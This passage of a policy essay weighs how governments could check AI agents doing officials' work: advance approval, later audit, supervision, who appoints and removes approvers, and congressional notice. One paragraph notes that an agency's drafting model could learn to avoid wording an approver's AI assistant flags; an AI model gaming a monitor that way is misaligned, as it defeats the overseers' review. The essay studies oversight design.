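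A judge who approves a plan gives up knowing what each agent will do, and the agents' work may drift from what the judge approved, as it can under any programmatic approval. A plan should therefore name the points at which an agent must stop and ask for approval again, such as before it opens the records of someone the plan does not mention. Plans suit work whose steps officials can predict, but they are less useful for an investigation in which each discovery determines the next search.

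A statute could cap the number of consequential actions at what the reviewers on duty can properly consider. At 30 minutes a file, each reviewer could consider 16 in an eight-hour day. Under this cap, the agency would have to choose its most important requests, and a surge of work could not reduce a judge's reading time to seconds.

Limiting the number of requests gives up much of the speed the government bought the system for. A delay might be acceptable when the ministry wants to read someone's messages, but software defending a hospital network from hackers cannot wait for approval. The law could exempt actions that affect only the government's own computers and that staff can quickly undo. A limit would also tempt agencies to combine several actions in one request, so it should count the people affected as well as the requests.

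Filling 625 approver posts every day of the year would take about 1,040 people if each worked 220 days. At an assumed £60,000 a year each, they would cost £62 million, four times IPCO's budget. A rich country could afford that for one department, but probably not for every agency that uses AI agents. If the approvers were part-time judges who worked 80 days a year, the department would need more than 2,800.

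Britain already lets people who are not judges approve its most common requests. But reviewers on a large staff would be less senior, and so less able to resist a minister, and they would be more likely to decide similar cases differently. Agencies might also learn which reviewers were lenient, so the office should assign files at random. Hiring is a good remedy for the lower rows of the table, where a few more reviewers would make a real difference.

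**Giving the approver an AI assistant.** In late 2024, IPCO began exploring AI tools for its own work. It says it will keep a human in the loop and not outsource its decisions to AI. That is a sensible starting point, but the radiologists' experience suggests that having a human in the loop may not be enough.

An AI assistant would be most useful for work that a tired reader does badly. It could flag that 40 small requests concern the same protest, that an attachment is missing, or that a renewal differs from what the agency promised last time. It should not recommend approval or refusal, because a judge might just follow the recommendation. The judge could also record a provisional view before opening the assistant's notes, which would take longer but would show how often the notes changed the decision.

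If an AI assistant halved the reading time, the department would still need more than 300 reviewers to check every action. To remove the bottleneck, the assistant would have to make most of the decisions itself. The approval process would then no longer restore the possibility of human refusal, which was lost when AI agents took over officials' work.

If the agency also drafts its applications with AI, its model could learn to avoid wording that the approver's AI assistant flags, without its requests being any more justified. The assistant should therefore read the original documents as well as the application, and the agency should never have a copy of the assistant to practise on.

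## When is later audit enough?

If officials act first and an auditor checks a sample of their work afterwards, judges are spared thousands of files and nobody has to wait for approval. The auditor can also see what officials did, whereas a judge who approves a tasking sees only a plan. But the auditor may discover an abuse too late to undo it.

IPCO's report for 2024 describes a case in which MI5 found that staff still had access to a covert camera after its authorization had ended. MI5 checked its other cameras and found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures for too long or staff had been slow to cancel an authorization. Nobody could have found these problems by reading the original applications.

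An approver also can't review a request that nobody makes. In 2022 and 2023, contractors for Britain's housing ministry used intermediaries with a false cover story to get information from 17 people about unsafe cladding. This counted as using covert human sources, which requires an authorization, but the ministry had no procedure for obtaining one. The ministry reported itself to IPCO in October 2023, but it had kept so few records that IPCO had to ask the contractors what they had done. A ministry that hires a company to run an AI tasking could know just as little about what the company did, so the contract should require the company to hand over complete logs.

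### What inspectors find

IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies, 84 of local authorities, 53 of prisons, and 36 of the intelligence agencies and Ministry of Defence. Inspectors interview staff and read records. In Scottish prisons, for example, they found that many staff were intercepting prisoners' communications without clear guidance, so the prison service could not show that the interception was necessary and proportionate.

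Inspectors grade the breaches they find. According to IPCO's *Inspection reports*, a "critical" finding requires immediate action, a "priority" finding comes with a deadline, and an "action" must be completed before the next inspection.

Much of what IPCO knows about errors comes from the authorities themselves. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. Public authorities and phone companies made another 1,730 reportable errors with communications data, equal to about 0.5 percent of authorizations. IPCO considers the culture of self-reporting strong, but it can't count errors that neither the authorities nor its inspectors notice.

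Auditors also need records, and some operations leave few. IPCO warns that when an intelligence agency examines a dataset on another organization's system, auditing the agency's access may often be technically impossible. The agency may also not want to leave records there that reveal whom it was looking for. An agency using AI could instead keep a sealed log on its own system.

Even a clear finding may not lead to a quick repair. IPCO complained for years about the ageing computer system that police use to manage intercepted material. The Home Office had planned to replace it in 2020, but announced in July 2024 that it would no longer build a central replacement.

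### Who hears about an error?

People affected by an error usually never learn of it. Under section 231 of the Investigatory Powers Act, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell them only if the error caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. A breach of their human rights is not enough by itself. This duty covers only errors by public authorities, so a phone company's mistake does not qualify, whatever harm it causes.

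Two errors met this test in 2023, according to IPCO, one involving the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. None did in 2024. EconoTimes reports that four did in 2025.

These notices matter because they must tell people of any right to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the tribunal can award compensation, cancel a warrant and order an agency to destroy what it collected. To complain, people must suspect that they were watched, but they don't have to prove it first.

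The tribunal also cannot repair some harms, such as the abuse suffered by Beth, the former partner of the MI5 informant Agent X. After she brought a case there, MI5 agreed to pay her an undisclosed sum, according to LBC's *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'*.

An AI statute that relies on audit should therefore have a lower threshold for telling people about violations. If a system unlawfully opened someone's private records, the auditor should tell that person as soon as doing so would no longer endanger an investigation.

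### The Dutch move from approval to supervision

The Netherlands has replaced some advance approvals with supervision during operations. Normally, a minister authorizes the use of an intrusive power, and a board called the TIB then decides whether the authorization is lawful. Two of the board's three members have judicial experience, and the third is a technical expert. Except in urgent cases, the agency cannot begin until the board agrees.

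TIB reviewed 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 of them (4.5 percent) unlawful, according to its annual report. The agencies revised almost 70 percent of the rejected requests, for instance by proposing to use the power in fewer cases, and TIB then approved them. An auditor could have criticized the original requests only after the agencies had acted on them.

The board refused one hacking request because the military intelligence service had not described technical risks the board already knew about. But a board that works from a plan can also misread it. In May 2025, the country's highest administrative court overturned one refusal because the board had misunderstood the operation's scope and how the agency would reduce the data it collected.

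The Dutch agencies complained that the 2017 intelligence law made them too slow, especially against hackers. The board decides about 96 percent of requests within a week, but a hacker can move to a new server in minutes. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 therefore relaxed some rules for investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes, chiefly Russia and China. For example, an agency can add a target's new identifiers to an approved hacking operation without going back to the board. A separate watchdog, the CTIVD, supervises the operation and can end it or order the agency to destroy data. The minister can challenge both bodies' rulings in court.

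The watchdog CTIVD (2025) explains that it lacked office space and staff, and could not fully supervise operations under the temporary law until 1 October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. Until then, the agencies could make little or no use of several of the new powers. Only 70 of the board's requests in 2025 came under the law.

The evaluations are correspondingly limited. The Ministers of the Interior and Kingdom Relations and of Defence (2025) could not say conclusively whether the law had achieved its purpose, but they expected good results because, they said, the parts already in use had made the agencies faster and more flexible. Their evidence for these effects came from interviews inside the two agencies. TIB (2025) wrote to parliament that it had not seen the significant increase in useful results from hacking operations that the law was intended to produce, but that it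 was too early for a full judgment. In questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, D66 party members asked what the ministers' optimism was based on, since they found no support for it in either watchdog's findings.

The law may even have slowed some operations. The ministers complained that a few of the board's decisions had taken more than four weeks. The board replied that it had to write longer rulings because of the new right of appeal, and that requests outside the new law had taken no longer than before.

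The CTIVD has never used its power to stop an operation or have data destroyed. It says that milder interventions worked, partly because the agencies knew it could go further. A watchdog that wants to keep its powers has a reason to say this, but the explanation is plausible, because an agency has more reason to accept advice from a body that can shut down its operation.

Dutch agencies may share some data from exploratory bulk interception with foreign services five days after informing the CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence watchdog, whose opinion on the transfer is only advisory. The CTIVD cannot investigate what happens to the data once it is abroad, so any harm is especially hard to undo. This is the watchdog's main complaint about its powers, and it reasonably wants a binding say before the transfer.

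Both Dutch bodies now want a single supervisor that would approve operations in advance and then follow them to the end. The government expects to change the law in 2028.

### Safeguards at every stage

European human rights law already requires several checks on bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged the British system in place before the double lock. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorize the operation at the start, the state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and the operation must be subject to independent supervision and later review.

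The court reasoned that the intrusion grows as the process continues. Storing millions of messages for a moment affects each sender slightly. Searching them for one person's address affects that person more, and an analyst who reads the messages and shares them intrudes further. The first approver cannot judge searches that analysts haven't chosen yet, and a reviewer at the end sees those searches only after the analyst has read the messages.

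The court praised Britain's checks after the event, which came from the commissioner who inspected interception and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but ruled that they could not make up for weaknesses earlier in the process. A minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants. The applications had not described the categories of search terms, and analysts had not needed internal approval before using terms linked to particular people.

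The court did not require a judge's approval at every step. For search terms linked to individuals, approval inside the agency could be enough if the other safeguards were in place. The judgment is about bulk interception and does not settle what government AI needs. Still, the interior ministry's protest list would involve a similar sequence of steps: gathering records, labelling people, showing officials their names and passing those names to the police.

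### How much harm can an audit undo?

Suppose 1 percent of AI taskings are bad, and each bad one causes 100 units of harm. Without any check, the expected harm is 1 unit per tasking. An approver who stops half of the bad taskings saves 0.5 units. An auditor who detects 80 percent of them could do better or much worse, depending on how much harm officials can still undo:

| Check | Harm saved if officials can undo 90% | Harm saved if officials can undo 10% |
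|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Audit alone | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.54 |

With these detection rates, audit does better than approval only if officials can undo more than 62.5 percent of the harm. The last row assumes that the auditor also detects 80 percent of the bad taskings that the approver missed. The benefit of using both would be smaller if the approver and the auditor tended to miss the same taskings.

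Approval also delays the 99 percent of taskings that are harmless. Suppose the delay is as bad as 0.3 units of harm per tasking. If officials can undo 90 percent of the harm from a bad tasking, adding approval to an existing audit prevents only another 0.14 units, which does not justify the delay. If they can undo only 10 percent, approval prevents another 0.46 units, which is enough to justify it.

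These figures leave out deterrence. An official who expects an audit may never order a bad tasking. When officials can undo only 10 percent of the harm, audit would have to deter about 46 percent of bad taskings to match the approver. That might be possible if auditors examined many cases and officials faced real penalties. But nobody faced a legal penalty after MI5 gave false evidence. Approval can deter too, as when US government lawyers drop drafts that the FISA court would refuse.

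Audit is least likely to deter a leader who expects the abuse to succeed before the auditor arrives. A minister who can use a list of organizers to break up the opposition before an election may be willing to accept a critical report the following year.

How much harm officials can undo also depends on when the auditor looks. If an AI system wrongly stops a family's benefits, staff can restore the money the next day with little damage done. After two months, the family may have lost its home. Supervision during the operation, as in the Netherlands, can therefore prevent much more harm than a yearly inspection, even if both find the same mistakes.

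### Matching the check to the task

The examples below are a starting point, because the same task can do very different amounts of harm in different settings.

| Government AI task | What officials can undo | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious traffic on the government's own network | Nearly everything, if they restore access quickly | Audit |
| Choosing tax returns for a human to examine | Most of it, by dropping the examination | Approval of the rules, then audit |
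| Stopping a benefit payment | Most of it for a few days, then less | Approval of the rules, then supervision within days |
| Adding a hacker's new server to an approved operation | Some of it, by stopping and deleting data | Supervision during the operation, then audit |
| Reading a protest organizer's messages | Little, because officials have learned the contents | Individual approval, then audit |
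| Sending private records to a foreign government | Very little | Individual approval, then audit |
| Disabling a foreign power station | Very little, if people die without electricity | Individual approval, supervision and audit |

When a task needs only later audit, someone must have the power to reverse the action. If an inspector finds a wrongly blocked account but can only recommend reopening it, the owner may wait months. The statute should let the supervisor suspend the system and order staff to restore what they can.

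Small harms can also become too numerous to reverse. A benefits office can quickly correct ten mistaken decisions, but a faulty update might stop payments to 100,000 people overnight. Staff could not reopen that many cases before rents fell due. The office should therefore need approval before installing an update that could affect so many people, even if it could easily reverse any single decision.

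## Who appoints the approvers, and who can remove them?

Suppose the interior ministry asks on Friday to search the records of all 40 or so protest organizers, and the approver refuses. Whether the approver has to fear the minister's anger on Monday depends on who made the appointment, how long it lasts and who can end it. Britain and the United States have different rules:

| | FISA court judges | British Judicial Commissioners |
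|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The chief justice alone | The prime minister, from people whom the Lord Chancellor and senior judges recommend |
| Who is eligible | Sitting federal trial judges | Serving or former senior judges |
| Length of term | Up to seven years | Three years |
| Second term | Never | Allowed |
| Who can remove them | Congress, by impeachment | Both Houses of Parliament, or the prime minister alone in a few cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment |
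| Who pays for their work | The judiciary, from money Congress votes | The Home Office |

The American statute requires the chief justice to choose 11 judges from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits (govinfo). It also limits their terms (OpenJurist). A FISA judge who refuses an application keeps a lifetime job in an ordinary court at the same salary. The president could decline to promote that judge to a higher court, but can do little else.

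### The chief justice's choices

*The Power to Appoint FISA Judges* (2014) quotes a 1978 speech in which Representative Allen Ertel objected that one chief justice would choose every judge on the new surveillance court and could "appoint people who have his predisposition". Chief justices serve for life, so one person's preferences could shape the court for decades. The chief justice also picks the three judges of the Court of Review, which hears the government's appeals.

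Charlie Savage of the New York Times examined the judges' backgrounds in 2013. Republican presidents had appointed 10 of the 11 to the federal bench. Of all the judges Chief Justice John Roberts had chosen since 2005, 86 percent were Republican appointees and half had worked for the executive branch. Of those his two predecessors chose, 66 percent were Republican appointees and 39 percent had worked for the executive branch.

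Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Even if 60 percent of the eligible judges had been Republican appointees, a random draw of 11 would include ten or more of them only about 3 percent of the time. But Roberts may have wanted former prosecutors, who know how investigations work, and ended up with more Republican appointees as a result.

A judge's background is also a poor guide to any one decision. John Bates, who wrote the 2011 ruling against the NSA's internet collection, was a former federal prosecutor. President George W. Bush had made him a judge, and Roberts had picked him for the FISA court. The greater danger is that judges with similar careers share blind spots. If most of them spent years presenting agents' sworn statements to courts, they may be too ready to believe such statements.

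After the Snowden leaks, members of Congress proposed several ways to spread the power to choose FISA judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence* (2014) describes one bill that would have let the president choose the judges with the Senate's consent, and another that would have let members of Congress choose them. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the chief judge of each circuit to put forward a candidate.

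Letting the president choose would be worse than the current system, because the head of the branch that applies for surveillance would pick the judges who rule on it. Presidents already appoint all federal judges, but they appoint them for life and to hear mostly unrelated cases. Letting members of Congress choose would probably produce a better balance of parties, but it would also encourage them to look for reliable votes. Blumenthal's plan is the best of the three, since a dozen or so chief judges are unlikely to share one person's preferences. For AI approvers, a lottery among willing judges with security clearances would further reduce any one person's influence over the choice, though it would sometimes select a judge with little relevant experience.

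### Three years at a time

Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the British prime minister can appoint a Judicial Commissioner only if the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland jointly recommend the candidate. The Lord Chancellor is a cabinet minister, so the government can block a candidate it dislikes.

Removing a commissioner mid-term normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, which is substantial protection because a government usually controls the Commons but not the Lords. But declining to renew a term requires no vote, so a commissioner who hopes for another three years has a reason to avoid conflict with the government near the end of the current term. The public might not be able to tell whether a commissioner who leaves was being punished or simply retiring.

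Senior judges are less vulnerable to this pressure than most people. Many commissioners have finished their main careers, have a judicial pension and do the job part-time. They have also spent years ruling against governments. Their record since 2018 supports this. They publicly adopted a demanding test for warrants, and IPCO has criticized the agencies by name. But these judges learned their independence in courts where they had secure tenure. If a new body for approving government AI hired 40-year-old engineers on three-year terms, they would be more vulnerable because they would still have mortgages and careers to think about.

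The budget is a weaker point. The Home Secretary issues many of the warrants that commissioners review and also funds IPCO, whose allocation fell in 2025/26. Nothing suggests the cut was a punishment, but an approver should not have to ask an applicant for staff. A commission of MPs already approves the budget of the National Audit Office, which examines government spending. Parliament could fund AI approvers in the same way and give them a single term of about seven years. The longer term might put off some retired judges, but those who accepted would have no reappointment to seek.

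### A watchdog without judicial tenure

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. Its five members need Senate confirmation, but they are not judges. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. According to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, this left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams. The board no longer had the quorum it needs to take official decisions.

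In 2023, the same three Democrats had outvoted two Republican colleagues to recommend requiring the FISA court's approval for searches for Americans' messages. One of the three, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist, so the board also lost his technical knowledge.

Felten and another dismissed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued. Members serve six-year terms, and LeBlanc could have stayed until 2028, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The case went to Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a former presiding judge of the FISA court. The statute did not expressly forbid the president to dismiss members, but in May 2025 Walton ruled in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that Congress had designed a non-partisan expert body that could not do its job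 if the president could dismiss members at will.

Six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling during the government's appeal. In its stay order in *LeBlanc* (2025), the court said Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to remove officials. Courts had occasionally read such a limit into a silent statute, but only for bodies that decide cases, and the privacy board only analyzes and advises.

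The dismissed members reasonably answer that an earlier version of the law said members served at the president's "pleasure", and that Congress deleted those words, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). Congress presumably meant the deletion to change something. But it could easily have written that the president could dismiss members only for misconduct, and it didn't.

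The appeals court paused the case while the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute, according to a case summary by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025). *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard argument in November 2026. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that the panel was also considering removals from a second board. Nobody had reported a decision by early December.

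Meanwhile, the board's staff published a Section 702 report that The Volokh Conspiracy considered a strong case for renewing the programme. Staff can write a useful report without most of the members, but they could not approve an AI tasking if the law gave that decision to the members.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Clearer wording in the law might have kept the privacy board's members in office in 2025, but it may no longer be enough to prevent such dismissals. The law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition rules, allowed a president to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner anyway, telling them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

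On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction. Chief Justice Roberts, who also picks the FISA court's judges, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it, and that voters then know whom to blame when the government acts badly.

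The FTC was an easy case for the majority because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power, and it left open whether Congress may protect from removal the judges of specialized courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

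Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted "chaos" over the unanswered questions in her dissent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She asked why the majority's logic would not also apply to specialized courts if deciding cases inside an agency is an executive power.

Courts have mostly sided with the president in later cases. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, argued that her board differed from the FTC because its members worked like appellate judges. The D.C. Circuit had already ruled against her, and on 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear her case. Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026) notes that the refusal sets no precedent. Hoff's *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's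 Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington also relied on *Slaughter* to reject a discrimination claim by a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which mainly investigates accidents.

### An AI approver inside an agency

Suppose Congress created an "AI Authorization Commission" as an executive agency, with five members who could refuse government requests to use AI. If they refused a request to list protest organizers, could the president dismiss them immediately?

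Their lawyers would have some good arguments. *Slaughter* mostly concerned agencies that enforce the law against private parties, whereas this commission would only answer requests from other parts of the government. Its work would resemble a court's more than the FTC's does. But Wilcox also compared her board to a court, and she lost. The commission could also stop the president's own officials from carrying out an operation, which is the kind of interference with presidential control that worried the majority.

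Under the two removal cases, Congress has a better chance of constitutionally protecting members of a purely advisory body from removal, because the body's work may not count as executive power. But such a body could not block a decision. Giving it a binding vote would make it a second lock, but would also make its members harder to protect.

Congress could try to make dismissals less useful to the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority before an agency acts. Suppose the AI commission had five seats and needed four votes to approve a request, even when some seats were empty. If the president dismissed two members, the remaining three could not approve any new tasking until the Senate confirmed a replacement. By contrast, when the privacy board lost its quorum, the surveillance programmes it reviewed continued.

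This rule would work only if the law barred temporary replacements and tightly limited emergency taskings. Even then, it would fail if the president's party controlled the Senate and confirmed loyal members. A member who survived the dismissals would also know why two colleagues had been removed, and could feel pressure to approve requests. An executive agency is therefore a poor choice for an American second lock, however carefully Congress drafts the agency's voting rules. Britain's Parliament has more freedom because it could protect a specialist commission with the same two-House removal vote that protects Judicial Commissioners.

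### Judges, specialists or both?

| | Panel of sitting judges | Specialist commission | Judges with technical advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Strong | Depends on the statute, and weak in an American executive agency | Strong for the judges, weaker for the advisers |
| Selection | Senior judges choose, perhaps from too narrow a group | Usually the government, with the legislature's consent | Senior judges choose the judges, who choose the advisers |
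| Funding | The courts' budget | A separate budget that ministers may control | The courts' budget, if advisers are court staff |
| Expertise | Law and evidence | Law and engineering | Law and engineering, but only judges vote |
| Main risk of capture | Too much trust in familiar agencies | Members want later jobs with agencies or AI companies | Judges follow advisers who have ties to agencies or companies |

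A panel of judges would handle the minister's anger best, but it could not test the ministry's technical claims.

A specialist commission could test requests to use AI, and its engineers would have a vote. The Dutch TIB, which includes a technical expert, shows that such a body can decide thousands of requests a year. But many people who understand advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that sell them or the agencies that use them, and may want to return. A long ban on such jobs would make recruitment very difficult. A two-year ban might be a workable compromise if members also stayed out of cases involving a former employer.

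IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel is the existing model for the third design. The Investigatory Powers Act requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to maintain the panel and lets the Commissioner appoint its members. They advise the Commissioner and ministers on how changing technology affects surveillance and how to use the powers less intrusively, but they have no vote on warrants. The panel's first chair, the statistician Sir Bernard Silverman, had previously been the Home Office's chief scientific adviser. He would have understood the government's systems unusually well, but people on the protest list might reasonably want an adviser with fewer ties to the government.

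Judges with advisers are the best choice for approving high-stakes AI taskings, as long as the advisers do more than explain technology in general terms. The advisers should work only for the judge and be able to run the ministry's system on test data before the judge decides. A judge who rejects an adviser's warning should have to explain why in writing, because otherwise a busy judge could easily ignore the warning.

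## Can a legislature hold the second key?

A president can't dismiss members of Congress, so they can refuse a request without the fear that members of an executive commission would have. They can also refuse simply because a plan is unwise, whereas a judge needs a legal ground. Congress already reviews covert action, one kind of dangerous secret operation, but the law entitles its members only to notice. O'Keefe's proposal for government AI would require their consent.

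### The finding and the notice

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Suppose the president wants the CIA to weaken a protest movement in a foreign capital by using an AI system to identify the organizers and send them forged messages that turn them against each other.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to make a "finding" before a covert action, which is a written determination that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must name in the finding every agency that will play a significant part in the operation, and specify whether outsiders such as a foreign government will too. A finding cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution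 or a federal statute.

If there is no time to write a finding, the president can decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. No agency may spend money on the operation until the president has issued the finding.

Under these requirements, the finding doesn't have to describe the AI system, its error rate or who may operate it. The rule about outsiders doesn't cover contractors, so the finding need not mention a company that runs the system under contract. Under the 48-hour exception, an AI system could send all the forged messages before anyone had written the finding.

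Next, the president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president can instead tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for the restriction and tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and roughly what it concerns. After 180 days, the president must either give both committees full access or explain in writing why not.

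The president can also give no advance notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Congress cannot veto an operation at any point in this process. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015) state that these rules do not make the committees' approval a condition for starting an operation. Erwin (2013), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, traces that provision to Senator Howard Baker, who pushed for it in 1980.

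### How Congress won the right to know

In its first decades, the CIA told a few senior legislators about some of its operations and told no legislators about others. *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's history of its relations with Congress, quotes Richard Helms, the agency's director from 1966 to 1973, on briefing Senator Richard Russell. Helms would begin to describe a plan, and Russell would ask whether he really thought they ought to do it. When Helms said yes, Russell accepted his judgment.

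In 1970 President Nixon ordered a covert campaign to keep the socialist Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. CIA records do not show that the agency briefed Congress. Richard Helms, then the CIA director, recalled that Senator William Fulbright seemed to know about the campaign anyway and threatened to expose it on the Senate floor. The campaign went ahead, and Nixon later intensified it.

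News of the Chilean operation caused an outcry in 1974, and that December Congress passed the Hughes–Ryan amendment. It required the president to personally approve each CIA covert action by finding it important to national security, and to give the appropriate committees "timely notice".

President Carter did not tell the committees in advance about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Erwin reports that most members understood the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought it reflected distrust. He suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, so at least somebody in Congress would know. Later that year Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure.

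The Reagan administration showed how little these rules could do against officials who ignored them. In 1985 the president let Israel sell American-made missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, without signing a finding or telling Congress. According to *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (U.S. Congress, 1987), he signed a finding in December that was supposed to authorize a shipment already made in November. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, destroyed it a year later because it would have embarrassed the president. Reagan signed further findings in January 1986 and, on Poindexter's advice, again did not tell Congress.

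A few months later, the CIA's director signed an agreement promising the Senate committee advance notice whenever an ongoing operation was to receive significant military equipment for the first time. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that the committee was negotiating for better notice while the administration was hiding the sale of missiles from it.

The CIA argued that its help with the November shipment was legal because the president approved it later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*, the Senate committee's staff replied that this reasoning would let intelligence officials present a president with a finished operation, "too late to be undone". A ban on retroactive approval therefore protects the president's control as well as Congress's.

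Congress added that ban to the statute in 1991, along with most of the present procedure. It also made the president responsible for keeping the committees informed, a duty that had belonged to the CIA's director and the agency heads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*.

President George H. W. Bush had vetoed an earlier version on 30 November 1990. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he objected mainly to a sentence that defined covert action to include asking a foreign government or private citizen to carry one out. Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* notes that no president had vetoed an intelligence authorization bill before. Bush signed a nearly identical bill in August 1991, and today's definition of covert action does not contain the sentence.

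The 1991 law did not settle what "timely" means. Its drafters said it meant within a few days. Bush wrote to the House committee that he expected to meet that deadline but might claim a constitutional power to wait longer.

### What legislators can do with a notice

Legislators who have been briefed can object. Representative Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said in 2009 that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. Erwin, who recounts this, also cites observers who think an administration would hesitate to proceed if the members it had briefed were united in opposition. Both claims are plausible, but Hoekstra's is one politician's account of an unnamed policy.

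Objecting is harder for the Gang of Eight. In a 2006 letter to the president that Erwin quotes, Representative Jane Harman complained that the eight could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. Senator Jay Rockefeller had complained in 2005 about the briefings on an NSA surveillance programme. Critics say members in such briefings sometimes had no chance to approve or disapprove.

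Legislators can also end an operation by withholding money, as Congress did in Angola. President Ford signed a finding in July 1975 to support two groups fighting for power there, and six committees received notice. Senator Dick Clark travelled to Africa the next month and discovered that South Africa's apartheid government was helping one of them. In November the New York Times obtained leaked secret testimony about American arms. Congress then banned CIA spending on the operation, and Ford signed the ban in February 1976. According to the CIA's history, this was the first covert action that Congress ended by denying funds.

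The notice worked in Angola because it gave Clark a reason to investigate. But the operation still ran for about seven months, and the dispute became public only through a leak. Leaks are a poor substitute for a vote because they can endanger people in the field and let one person decide for everyone.

An AI operation might be over long before Congress could cut off its money. The CIA can start a covert action without a new vote by drawing on a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. A campaign of forged messages would also cost far less than arming a rebel group, and might never need more than the reserve.

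Officials can evade a funding ban too. In 1984, Congress cut off money for the military operations of the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel group, after learning that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbours without properly notifying legislators. The president and his staff had already begun to seek money elsewhere. By early 1986 they had secretly raised $34 million from other countries, and private donors had given another $2.7 million.

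"Traditional military activities" are exempt from being reported to the intelligence committees as covert actions, although they can look much the same from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) says that advance notice is not typical for sensitive operations that support a larger military campaign. An administration that wanted to avoid a presidential finding for an AI system might therefore give the work to the armed forces.

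In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee voted to let the committees, instead of the president, decide when to restrict a notice. The White House threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress settled for requiring written reasons for a restriction, along with the 180-day rule. Senator Schiff's bill on surveillance AI would also require only notice.

### O'Keefe's vote on each system

A covert action goes ahead unless Congress stops it. O'Keefe would reverse that default for dangerous AI systems, which would stay switched off until Congress allowed them. O'Keefe held legal and policy research roles at OpenAI before moving to LawAI, a research group on AI and law, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*.

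Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and ban AI from them unless a statute expressly allowed it. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the regular armed forces from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly permits it.

The same law would approve in advance any systems that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, perhaps including "narrow" AI built for limited jobs. It would also approve testing and development in advance, because an agency can't describe a system to Congress until it has built one. Congress would fund prototypes generously so that companies would take part despite the risk of rejection. Agencies would brief the committees during development and ask them which tests to run.

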